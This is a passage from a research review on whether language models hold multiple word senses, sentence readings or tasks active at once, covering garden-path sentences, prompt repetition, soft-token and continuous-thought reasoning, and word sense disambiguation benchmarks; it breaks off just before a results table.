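The claim that both readings are active requires only some features for each, so low faithfulness doesn't refute it. But low faithfulness means we can't use the labelled features to work out how strongly the model favours either reading, or how it chooses between them.

The features also seem to matter only briefly. Hanna and Mueller completed the sentences and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia gave the same answer to nearly every question and scored 50%. Gemma answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for the "knew" sentences and 70.9% for the "signed" sentences.

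Gemma apparently answered the questions without repairing its first reading or working out a new grammatical one. If it had used its earlier readings, the same features should have mattered again, but the features that mattered for the questions overlapped with the earlier ones by only 0% and 0.2%. Changing the earlier ones also hardly affected the answers, and many of the features behind the answers simply promoted "Yes". The true overlap could be larger, though, because these sets of features are so incomplete.

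### From sentence readings to word senses

Hanna and Mueller's results make it plausible that a model could also keep two senses of "bank" active. In both cases, accounting for both possibilities can make next-word predictions more accurate. But a feature for the riverside sense of "bank" would be useful far less often than features for subjects and objects, which occur in almost every sentence, so a model may be less likely to learn it. The neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa examined rarely responded to only one sense of a word, which suggests that researchers may have trouble finding a separate set of features for each sense to compare.

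Regneri and colleagues came closest to testing this directly on homographs, using invented words such as "structalade". In their small GPT-2-type models, when a sentence contained no clue, its vector tended to be closer to the vector of the same sentence with the more frequent original word.

This shows which sense a model leans toward, but not whether the other is active. In the toy example, where the entries stand for word form, finance and river, the vector (1, 0, 0) represents neither sense of "bank". Its cosine is 0.64 with both the lender sense, (1, 1.2, 0), and the riverside sense, (1, 0, 1.2). The vector (1, 0.6, 0.6) represents both senses equally, and its cosine with each is 0.84. We can distinguish the two vectors here because we know what each entry stands for. In a trained model, a similarity of 0.84 to each sense could mean that the vector represents both senses or neither.

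Scott and colleagues used real homographs, but they measured the distance between two uses of a word, which doesn't show whether the unwanted sense is active in either use. Madureira and colleagues mention a related study by Jurayj and others, which also used garden-path sentences and found periods of ambiguity in GPT-2's vectors that didn't always show in its output.

Researchers could adapt Hanna and Mueller's method to "bank" by finding features that respond to "savings bank" but not "river bank", and the reverse. They would then measure both sets in sentences without a clue, such as "They talked about the bank". Removing the river features should make words such as "mud" less likely a few tokens later without changing the probability of "loan". If both sets are active and each has its own effect, the model has kept both senses.

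### When the clue comes after the word

In "The bank by the river was", a causal model computes the vector for "bank" before "river" arrives and never changes it. Any correction has to appear in the vectors of later tokens.

Suppose that in the toy model, "bank" has the vector (1.0, 0.8, 0.4), which leans toward finance. An attention head at "was" gives a weight of 0.4 to "bank", whose value is (0, 0.8, 0.4), and 0.6 to "river", whose value is (0, 0, 1.5). The head then adds

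0.4 · (0, 0.8, 0.4) + 0.6 · (0, 0, 1.5) = (0, 0.32, 1.06)

The vector for "was" now leans strongly toward the river sense, while the vector for "bank" still leans toward the finance sense. A later token can get the correct sense by attending to "was" or to both "bank" and "river". If it attends only to "bank", it gets the outdated lean toward finance.

If a model interprets a late clue correctly, that doesn't prove it had both senses active beforehand. Keeping both in the vector for "bank" would help, because a later token could then use whichever fits. But even if the vector were (1.0, 0.8, 0), its word-form entry would still identify the word, and an MLP at a later token could combine that with "river" to produce the riverside sense.

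The restriction also means researchers can't find a correction at the word itself. Regneri and colleagues, for example, measured a late clue's effect at the end of the sentence.

### Rerunning a model after every word

A bidirectional model such as BERT can change the vector for "bank" in response to a later clue, but it normally receives the whole sentence at once. To follow the change, Madureira and colleagues ran BERT and RoBERTa from scratch on the first word of a sentence, then on the first two words, and so on. They call this procedure restart-incrementality.

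Their simplest sentences are close to cases of word ambiguity. In "This is the public", the last word is a noun, but if "service" follows, "public" describes the service. Across 281 phrases of this kind, adding the second noun moved the first noun's vector in BERT's last layer by an average cosine distance of almost 0.41. In comparison phrases with a comma in place of the second noun, a word's vector moved by 0.34 on average when the next token was added, so much of the movement may occur whenever any token is added. But the second noun moved the vectors of all the earlier words more than the comma did. The difference was largest for the first noun, especially in the middle layers.

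They also used two types of garden-path sentence, with 24 sentences of each type. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", a reader first takes the grant to be what the professor noticed. As BERT received "the grant", the vector for "noticed" moved away from its final value. One word after "gained", the vector was close to its final value. When that word arrived, the vector for the first verb moved by 0.15 in these sentences and by 0.14 in the other type. In sentences without the ambiguity, a word's vector moved by about 0.05 when the fourth word after it arrived.

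BERT therefore seems to adopt an early reading and then revise it, which is different from holding two readings at once. If a word's vector moves a long way when the clue arrives, that suggests, if anything, that the model had leaned toward the wrong reading. The test is also artificial, because BERT learned from complete text and may handle fragments unusually. When Madureira and colleagues tried words that can be either a noun or a verb, such as "can", the results were inconclusive. They note that with these words it is harder to separate the effect of the ambiguity from the effect that any new word has on its neighbour.

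In causal models, later words can't change the vectors of earlier words, so the researchers had to use a different comparison. They compared "The professor noticed the grant" with "The professor noticed that the grant", where "that" settles the structure in advance. Even after they subtracted the effect of the extra word, the vectors in GPT-2's middle layers differed. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 had not settled on the correct reading in the ambiguous version.

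In GPT-2's last layer, the difference was close to zero. They interpret this as meaning that the vectors behind its predictions were practically the same in both versions. But Ethayarajh had found that the vectors of even random words point in almost the same direction in that layer, so a small cosine distance there is weak evidence for that interpretation. In OPT, another causal model, the difference remained in the last layer.

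### "The old man the boat"

Some garden-path sentences depend on homographs. In "The old man the boat", "old" is a noun meaning old people and "man" is a verb meaning to crew. The words that show this come after "man", so a causal model can't use them when it computes the vector for "man".

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, used such sentences to compare ways of reading a model's activations. They argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders treat each token as if it were independent of the ones before, although much of a token's vector can be predicted from its context. Their alternative splits the vector in two:

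x = predictable part + new part

A small attention layer computes the predictable part of each activation from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder handles the rest. The researchers trained both kinds of system on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and tested them on 50 garden-path sentences and 50 clear versions, such as "The sailors man the boat".

For each sentence, they compared the average codes (lists of feature activations) for the subject, the verb and the object. The similarities between the predictable codes were nearly the same in the ambiguous and clear versions, and matched the correct structure by linking "man" to "the boat". With ordinary autoencoders, the similarities differed a lot between versions and often matched the misleading structure, in which "the old man" is a phrase.

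Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part captures the correct structure. They assume, without testing it, that the model must store all valid readings together until it reaches the object. The code for "man" is the same in "The old man sat down", because it depends only on "man" and the words before it. Any sign of the correct structure must therefore come from the codes for "the boat".

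The similarities might also be stable simply because the predictable part captures little of the difference between ambiguous and clear sentences. That part is designed to capture what changes slowly across a text, and it accounted for about three-quarters or more of the size of the reconstructed vectors.

The experiment is more convincing as a warning about ordinary autoencoders. If their features show only the misleading reading of "man", the other reading may still be present in the model's activations. Hanna and Mueller's positive result is less vulnerable to this problem, because they found features for both readings and checked by steering that these features affected the output.

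### Giving the model the text twice

Repeating the text is a simple way around the causal restriction. In "The bank was steep. The bank was steep.", the second "bank" can attend to the first "steep".

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether causal models use this. They had GPT-4 write groups of three sentences that began identically: a reference sentence, one whose ending paraphrased the reference's, and one whose ending had a different meaning. When a causal model reads each sentence once, its vectors for the shared beginning are the same in all three. When Mistral-7B received each sentence twice, its vectors for the beginning of the second copy were usually closer to the reference's for the paraphrase than for the sentence with a different meaning, so those vectors contained information from the end of the sentence.

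The technique also made models better at representing whole texts. It raised scores on a standard collection of tasks, such as finding related documents, by more than 9% without further training, but by only about 0.7% after the researchers fine-tuned the model to represent texts.

Repetition can improve answers too. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven chat models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models did significantly better in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

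The multiple-choice results come closest to testing a late clue. When the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without the question as context, much as it processes "bank" before "steep". Repetition helped more in this order than when the question came first.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. If a model writes "the bank was steep" in its reasoning, this second "bank" comes after the clue in the prompt and can attend to it. The causal restriction may therefore matter less for models that reason before they answer.

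*PARTREP* (2026) tests repeating only the tokens that are hardest to predict from the preceding text, on the assumption that the model can't easily recover them from context. Across Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 models, this kept most of the benefit of full repetition while storing 59.4% as much attention data. The repeated tokens wouldn't necessarily include an ambiguous word, though. "Bank" is easy to predict after "She deposited the money in the", and a word can be hard to predict without being ambiguous.

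None of these studies measured word senses. Capone and colleagues took word vectors from a repeated copy, but only from the last few layers, where the vectors may mainly reflect the next word. A better test would compare the two copies of "bank" at every layer, in pairs such as "The bank was steep" and "The bank was insolvent". In the first copy, the vectors for "bank" must be identical across the two sentences. Any difference in the second copy would have to come from the clue, and researchers could then check whether that difference points toward the right sense.

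### Image generators that draw both senses

An image generator asked for a picture of a bat sometimes draws an animal and a baseball bat together. Rassin and colleagues reported this in OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and called it homonym duplication. White and Cotterell (2022) reproduced it in *Schrödinger's Bat* using Stable Diffusion, a smaller model that they could examine. The duplication happened even when the prompt made the meaning clear, as in "a baseball bat inside a spooky cave".

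Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into vectors with a text encoder called CLIP. It then starts from random noise and removes some at each step, guided by those vectors. White and Cotterell propose that the vector for "bat" contains both senses and that nothing in this process forces the generator to produce only one of them.

They first showed that the generator can draw two things from one blended input. They averaged the encodings of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generated 30 images for each pair:

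| Content of the image | Share |
|---|---|
| Both things | 41.5% |
| Only the first | 35.2% |
| Only the second | 20.0% |
| Neither | 3.3% |

These figures cover only pairs that the researchers had already seen produce both things, so they don't show how often blending works in general. Blending "cat" and "dog", for example, produced a hybrid animal instead of a cat and a dog.

For real homographs, White and Cotterell wrote sets of similar prompts, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They estimated a direction for each sense from the differences between the vectors for "bat". They then removed one sense's direction from the vector in a new prompt and added the other's. The images shifted toward the intended sense for "bat" and other words, including "bass", "crane" and "seal".

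The edits show that these directions influence what the generator draws. They are weaker evidence that an unedited vector is a sum of both senses, and one of the paper's measurements is evidence against this. White and Cotterell built each sense's direction to be nearly at right angles to the vectors for the other sense, so if the vector for an ambiguous "bat" were a sum of the two senses with positive weights, its dot product with each direction should be positive. In most ambiguous prompts, both dot products were negative. A simple sum doesn't fit this result, although the directions are rough estimates from a few handwritten sentences, and the vectors may share a large component that affects the sign.

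White and Cotterell also explain why a text model wouldn't produce such doubles even if it had both senses active. An image has room for both objects, but a program translating "a bat" into French has to output either the word for the animal or the word for the club. The next word depends on that choice, so the rest of the translation will normally stick to the same sense. Text that consistently uses one sense is therefore no evidence that the model had only that sense active before it produced the first word.

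## Can a model follow two different inputs or tasks at once?

Researchers have also tested whether a model can handle several tasks or inputs at once, not just several senses of one word. Prompts that call for several tasks lead to mixed predictions. But when researchers replace a word with a blend of two words, most trained models process the blend much as if it were just one of them.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

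A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. After "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", it will probably complete "Italy →" with "Rome". Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested what happens when the examples come from different tasks. Each prompt had 20 examples of every task in a set, in random order, followed by a new input:

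| Input | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Two numbers to add | give the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish |
| A country | name its capital, name its continent, or capitalize its name |
| Two numbers joined by "@" | copy the first, copy the second, or add them |
| A word | give its first or last letter, in lower or upper case |

They ran 100 prompts for each set on GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. In every set, all three models typically gave noticeable probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks. For example, after a prompt ending in "91 + 83 →", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22.

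If the models had followed the proportions of the examples exactly, each answer would have had a probability of 0.25. Instead, the models clearly favored some answers, such as digits for Llama and capital cities for GPT-3.5, and all three gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word. Xiong and colleagues also tested smaller Qwen-1.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones generally handled more tasks at once and followed the proportions more closely.

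They call this ability "task superposition", but it concerns a model's predictions and is unrelated to feature superposition. They describe it roughly as a weighted sum:

p(output) ≈ Σ p(output | task) · p(task)

The prediction after "She went to the bank and" can have the same form even if the model doesn't represent two senses. Arithmetic gives somewhat better evidence, because a table of word frequencies would not contain the answer to most sums. However, all four addition tasks need the same sum, so the model could add the numbers once and leave only the language of the answer undetermined. The "@" prompts are a better test because copying a number and adding two numbers are different computations. On these prompts, the models gave almost all of the probability to the three correct answers.

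Models can follow two tasks at once without being trained on prompts that mix tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type model with 86 million parameters to pick out one character from a string of eight. The character's position depended on the task, and each training prompt contained only one task. When they gave the model a prompt with equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth characters, it assigned each answer a probability of about 0.5.

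These tasks are short, so they may not show how much a model can do in parallel. A LessWrong post, *testing for parallel reasoning in llms*, describes harder tests, such as applying a function repeatedly. When given two independent problems, the models completed no more steps in total than on one. For example, a model that can do six steps on a single problem would manage about three on each of two.

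### What happens after the first token

Xiong and colleagues say a model tends to settle on a single task after the first token of an answer. They call this "generation collapse" and mention it as a limitation, but they don't measure it.

The weighted sum predicts this within one answer. If only the Spanish answer begins with "ciento", that token rules out the other tasks. As in the translation of "a bat", sticking to one task after that doesn't show that only one was active before. But the model may also have done less in parallel than the full answers suggest. To predict "ciento", it only has to determine that the two numbers add up to between 101 and 199. It can work out the remaining digits after the language is settled.

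If a prompt has 20 examples of each of two tasks, adding one more answer changes the ratio only from 20:20 to 21:20. A model that follows the examples should therefore keep giving both kinds of answer on later inputs. Researchers could test this by letting a model answer many inputs in a row and counting how often it performs each task.

### Blending the tasks inside the model

Xiong and colleagues used task vectors to find out how a model represents a mixture of tasks. A task vector is an internal vector that encodes the task shown by a prompt's examples. Inserting it while the model processes a new input makes the model perform that task.

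One experiment compared task vectors from single-task and mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B, plotting them on two axes chosen to separate the tasks. When a prompt mixed examples of two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone. When a prompt had equal numbers of examples from three tasks, its vector lay near the middle of the three single-task vectors.

A vector halfway between two tasks could represent both or neither, just as a vector halfway between two senses of "bank" could. Xiong and colleagues therefore made their own mixtures,

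v = λ · v(task 1) + (1 − λ) · v(task 2)

and inserted them into the model. The correct answers for both tasks then received probability, so a mixed vector can indeed lead to both. But wrong answers were more likely than with a real mixed prompt, and the probabilities followed λ less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that mixing task vectors is enough to produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

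They also proved that a seven-layer transformer can perform several tasks at once. Their hand-designed model applies every task to each example and checks which task gives the answer shown. It then applies every task to the new input and weights each answer by how many examples that task matched. There is no evidence that trained models work this way.

### Soft tokens

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token, but only one token goes into the text. Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the alternatives by feeding the model a soft token, a weighted sum of the tokens' starting vectors:

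e = Σ p(i) · e(i)

If "add" has a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 · e(add) + 0.4 · e(multiply). This was meant to let the model pursue both lines of reasoning.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming:

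| | Ordinary tokens | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

To find out why soft tokens lowered the scores, they examined nearly a million reasoning steps in QwQ-32B. At each step, they used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the model's prediction after the soft token with its predictions after the most likely token alone and the second most likely token alone. This measure is related to KL divergence, but it has a maximum and doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions. The soft token's prediction was usually almost the same as the most likely token's, but often as different as possible from the second most likely token's.

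In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues chose steps where the two leading tokens led to different predictions, and blended the two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the top five predictions for each token alone and the top ten for the blend, so the blend's list had room for both sets of five. Over the first two or three layers, that list came to include more of both sets. After that, it included more of the first token's predictions, eventually all five, and fewer of the second token's.

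The results from early layers are weak evidence that the model briefly follows both paths, because the logit lens is less reliable there. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's actual prediction, so the first token clearly dominates. But a list of ten tokens doesn't show how much probability remains for the second token's continuations.

Wu and colleagues argue that soft tokens create a feedback loop in which the most likely token at each step determines the next prediction. Adding random noise to the weights raised the scores slightly above those for ordinary tokens. The noise changes which token has the largest weight, so the gain doesn't require the model to follow two paths at once.

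### How mixed were the soft tokens?

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) also tested QwQ-32B with soft tokens. Every 50 steps, they replaced the soft token with its most likely token and compared the resulting vectors, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. They conclude that the model reduces the blend to a single interpretation within the first few layers.

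But the soft tokens contained little to reduce. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured how mixed they were by their entropy,

H = −Σ p(i) · ln p(i)

which is 0 for a single token and 0.69 for an even blend of two. The average in QwQ-32B was only 0.18 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A blend of two tokens with that entropy has weights of about 96% and 4%. If the tokens' starting vectors have the same length and are at right angles, the cosine between this blend and the likeliest token is

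0.96 / √(0.96² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.999

before the model has processed anything. It is hardly surprising that the vectors remain similar. Wu and colleagues' comparison of a million steps may have the same weakness, because it used the same model and the soft tokens it normally produces.

The values also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so most of the soft tokens were probably close to a single token and a few were real blends. Even those blends often mixed punctuation marks or prepositions, which wouldn't lead to different lines of reasoning.

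To answer this objection, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blended the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens with equal weights. In the middle layers of QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B, the blend's vectors were still close to those for the most likely token alone. Since the weights were equal, they can't explain this result. The preceding text, which made that token the most likely, may also have biased the model's interpretation of the blend toward it. Or the middle layers may mostly reflect the preceding text, whatever the last token is. Comparing the blend with the second most likely token alone would help distinguish these explanations.

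They also blended random tokens in Pythia-1B. The entropy of the model's predictions fell sharply in the last layers but stayed high in a version with random weights. They attribute the fall to training on next-token prediction. But low entropy only means the model is confident about the next token, not that it has chosen one of the blended tokens. A network with random weights is uncertain after any input, so its high entropy doesn't show that it preserved the blend.

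### Asking a model about a blend

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) gives a more convincing demonstration with models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One question is "What color is ___?", with the blank filled by a blend of 50% "blood", 25% "grass" and 25% "sky". If the model preserved the proportions, it would answer "red" half the time. Across six such sets of words and ten versions of the question, the word with 50% of the weight determined the answer 99.5% of the time.

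Softmax exaggerates the top score's advantage, but that probably can't explain all of this. Suppose each word alone gives its own colour a score 10 points above the other two. If the model averaged the scores in proportion to the blend, "red" would lead by 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 points and get a probability of 86%. For "red" to reach 99.5%, each word alone would have to give its colour a lead of about 24 points.

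Backour then used 1,000 questions with blends of two words, such as "lava" and "fridge" in a question about temperature. If h(w) is a layer's vector when the first word has weight w, the weight that remains at that layer is

α(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

This measures how far h(w) lies along the line from the second word's vector to the first word's. A model gets a score of 1 if α always equals w, and 0 if it switches abruptly from one word to the other at w = 0.5. These are the scores at the last layer, compared with versions of the same models that have random weights:

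| | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.16 | 0.57 |

Training makes models worse at preserving blends, and larger models are worse at it than smaller ones. Part of the effect of size comes from the architecture, since scores also fall with size in models with random weights. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score was 0.82 after the first layer, 0.51 a quarter of the way through and 0.33 at the end. Much of the drop happened early, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

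### Why feedback favours one token

Soft Thinking turns each prediction into the next input, and Backour shows that this loop can destroy a blend even if the transformer itself passes it on perfectly. Consider two tokens, A and B, and let w be the weight of A. Let Δ(A) be how far the model's score for A exceeds its score for B after a pure A, and let Δ(B) be the same difference after a pure B. After a blend, the difference is

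w · Δ(A) + (1 − w) · Δ(B)

and softmax turns it into the next weight. The table starts with a 55/45 blend. In one case each token strongly favours itself, with differences of +4 and −4, and in the other the differences are only +1 and −1.

| Step | Weight of A, strong preference | Weight of A, weak preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.506 |
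| 5 | 0.968 | 0.502 |

With strong preferences, the small lead grows until A has nearly all the weight, much as in the networks from the 1980s where senses inhibited each other. With weak preferences, every blend drifts toward 50/50. In both cases the original proportions disappear. In this symmetrical example, the behaviour changes when the differences are +2 and −2. Backour measured the equivalent quantity in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it and found it mostly above this threshold, so the leading token should end up with nearly all the weight.

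This loop has no counterpart in ordinary text. A model receives "bank" as a single token, and when it writes, it gets back only the chosen token, not a blend of the possible tokens.

### The case for parallel search

Some researchers skip softmax and feed the model's last-layer vector directly back as its next input. Hao and colleagues introduced this method, called Coconut, in 2024. The vectors, called continuous thoughts, replace written reasoning steps.

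Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can use continuous thoughts to search a graph in parallel. The model receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination it can reach. After c steps, its thought is

t(c) = (1/√N) · Σ e(v)

where the sum runs over all N points v that are at most c links from the start. If the links are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, the thoughts are

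t(0) = e(A)

t(1) = (e(A) + e(B) + e(C)) / √3

t(2) = (e(A) + e(B) + e(C) + e(D) + e(E)) / √5

A written step would have to name B or C, and the model might need to come back later to try the other.

The first layer of Zhu and colleagues' transformer collects the two ends of each link in one place. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at a point it already contains, and adds the points where those links end. The MLP then removes weak entries and gives the rest equal weight, whereas winner-take-all selection would keep only the strongest entry.

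This takes at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between its points. For written reasoning in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best method known needs on the order of n² steps for n points, but nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many. The proof also assumes that the starting vectors of all tokens are at right angles to each other, so the model needs at least as many dimensions as tokens.

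Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on such problems, and it solved nearly all of them. Models that wrote out their steps solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with 12. The first model's thoughts were more similar to the vectors of points it could already have reached than to those of other points. But its search was less even than in the proof. By the fourth step, it gave links on the correct path several times as much attention as the average link it could have followed. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) examines how training produces such thoughts on the same kind of problem.

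### Do trained models search in parallel?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether existing language models learn to do this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, to use Coconut on graph problems written as sentences, such as "Every dax is a wug". The models answered 93% to 100% of the questions correctly, but removing the continuous thoughts lowered their accuracy by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer already dominated the first thought. The model had apparently learned to answer directly from the question.

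The results were different for small GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the problems:

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

In the two-layer model, the thoughts gave the most probability to the correct next point but also gave a good deal to other points one link away. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model follows several candidates. The same pattern also appeared in a model that had first learned to write out its steps, so training on next-token prediction doesn't always prevent it.

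These models depend on their thoughts, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. A score of 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two destinations, so without its thoughts the model probably often named some other point. For the fine-tuned models, by contrast, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two possible answers.

The signs of parallel search also faded with depth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the final answer appeared early and the thoughts showed no step-by-step progress. Width mattered more than depth. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with 2 layers and 768 dimensions solved 96% of the problems, while the one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions solved 72%. This would make sense if a thought needs many dimensions to keep several points apart.

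A thought that gives some probability to several points might only reflect the model's uncertainty about the next step. Researchers could test whether the model continues from all of them by removing one point's direction from a thought. If it does, removing C in the example should make E disappear from the next thought but leave D.

### Newer training methods

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, agree with Wu and colleagues that models without special training don't follow several paths when they receive soft tokens. They therefore trained models to produce soft tokens that each summarize a piece of written reasoning. On four sets of arithmetic problems, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 55.8% with about 10 soft tokens and 53.8% with about 57 written tokens.

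They then wrote several alternative solutions to each problem and checked how well the soft tokens matched each one. By their measure, the evidence was spread over about three or four solutions. But the solutions share steps. In one example, several include 20 × 0.5 = 10, so a soft token that represents this step counts as evidence for all of them. A stricter test would be to alter the soft tokens to remove a step that only one solution uses, then check what the model does next.

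A soft token can also mix several words from a single line of reasoning. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) trained models using the average of several consecutive tokens as each input. Their method and earlier ones, including a successor of Coconut, worked fairly well when they replaced solutions of about 25 to 62 tokens. With more realistic solutions of about 350 tokens, the best method was only about 40% as accurate as written reasoning.

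Deng and colleagues' method, which Yerram and colleagues did not include in their comparison, did better on harder problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 79.8% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 73.8% for written reasoning. However, a limit of about 4,000 tokens may have cut some of the written solutions short. Higher accuracy with fewer steps could also come from either compressing one solution or following several.

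### Why a blend is not a homograph

The experiments with soft tokens are weak evidence about whether a model can keep two senses of "bank" active. A blend of "blood" and "sky" is an input that the model never met in training, and nothing in training rewarded it for preserving the proportions. "Bank" is an ordinary token that occurs in many texts about lenders and rivers. When the context doesn't show which sense is meant, a model predicts the next word best if it allows for both. Training can therefore reward the model for keeping both senses open, as it can with the continuous thoughts of a model trained from scratch.

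A blend also combines two word forms, and the model can handle the unfamiliar vector by treating it as the nearest real word. "Bank" is already a real word, so even if its starting vector is a mixture of its senses, the layers could learn how to process that vector throughout training.

The results from mixed prompts don't directly apply to ambiguous words either. Twenty examples of each task give a model strong evidence that both tasks are relevant, while "They met at the bank" gives no such evidence for both senses. The mixed prompts also show what a model predicts after it has read all the examples, which may differ from how it represents a single ambiguous word.

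A researcher could use Backour's questions to compare a homograph with a blend by asking "Is [_] hard or soft?" and filling the gap in turn with "racket", "hamster", an even blend of the two, and "bat". If the model gave one answer a very high probability for the blend but gave both answers a fair probability for "bat", we could infer little about homographs from its failure to preserve blends.

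## How often do models pick the right sense, and can they tell when both apply?

On a standard English test of word senses, the best models tested in 2026 choose the right sense about 95% of the time. In most of their errors, they confuse senses that a less detailed dictionary would merge. But every question in such a test has a single right answer, so the scores don't measure whether a model recognises that a sentence allows two senses. Puns and deliberately ambiguous sentences test this better, although a model can also do well on them for the wrong reasons.

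### Choosing from a dictionary's list

In the usual test, a model receives a sentence, one word from it, and a list of that word's WordNet senses, and has to pick the sense that fits the sentence. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to chat models with 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. In one sentence, someone hears a building cracking overhead, and the options for "building" were a structure with walls and a roof, the act of constructing something, the construction business, and the people inside a building.

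Their main test set has 4,917 items. They also used 476 hard cases that earlier specialised programs had all got wrong, and 370 items from 42 subject areas. These are the percentages correct, without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Main test | Hard cases | 42 subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3 | 13.9 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 39.5 | 74.6 |
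| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 45.6 | 76.8 |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 7.4 | 56.6 |

Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 65.2% on the main test, higher than the smallest Llama model's score. ConSeC is a transformer-based program trained specifically to pick word senses. Its low score on the hard cases mostly reflects how those cases were chosen. With them removed from the main test, ConSeC beat GPT-4o by 88.5% to 85.0%. Its larger deficit across the 42 subject areas is better evidence that chat models cope with unfamiliar text.

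Specialised training can help a language model too. *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a medium-sized fine-tuned model outperformed both the chat models without this training and the best specialised programs on the paper's own version of the task.

The order of the options affects the results. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, the average score fell from 76.5% to 74.7%. Llama-3.2-1B's score fell from 56.3% to 40.4%, while GPT-4o's fell by only one point. They attribute the drops to a bias toward early options. But WordNet generally lists frequent senses first, so the normal order also contains useful information, and a model that uses it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

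On 400 of the same items, an expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%. A second expert judged 25 of GPT-4o's 70 errors serious, but only 2 of the first expert's 35. The other errors were borderline, and GPT-4o and the first expert mostly made them on different items.

The models scored higher when they could explain a word freely. On words from the main test, the judge accepted 96% of GPT-4o's explanations and 95.75% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Llama got the highest score on any test, 98%, on a new collection of news sentences, but only 84% on the 42 subject areas. These scores are not directly comparable with the multiple-choice scores, because an explanation of "building" as the place where the speaker is standing could pass without distinguishing the structure from its occupants, a distinction the multiple-choice test requires.

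### Wrong labels and very fine senses

By 2026, models were so accurate that mistakes in the test noticeably affected their scores. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started from the same 4,917 items and flagged 363 where at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the label. Three lexicographers then chose a sense for each, without seeing the old label or one another's answers. Where at least two agreed, their choice became the new label. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no majority or no suitable answer.

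The table shows how the same answers score against the original labels, a 2022 correction, and the new labels. The last column merges closely related senses.

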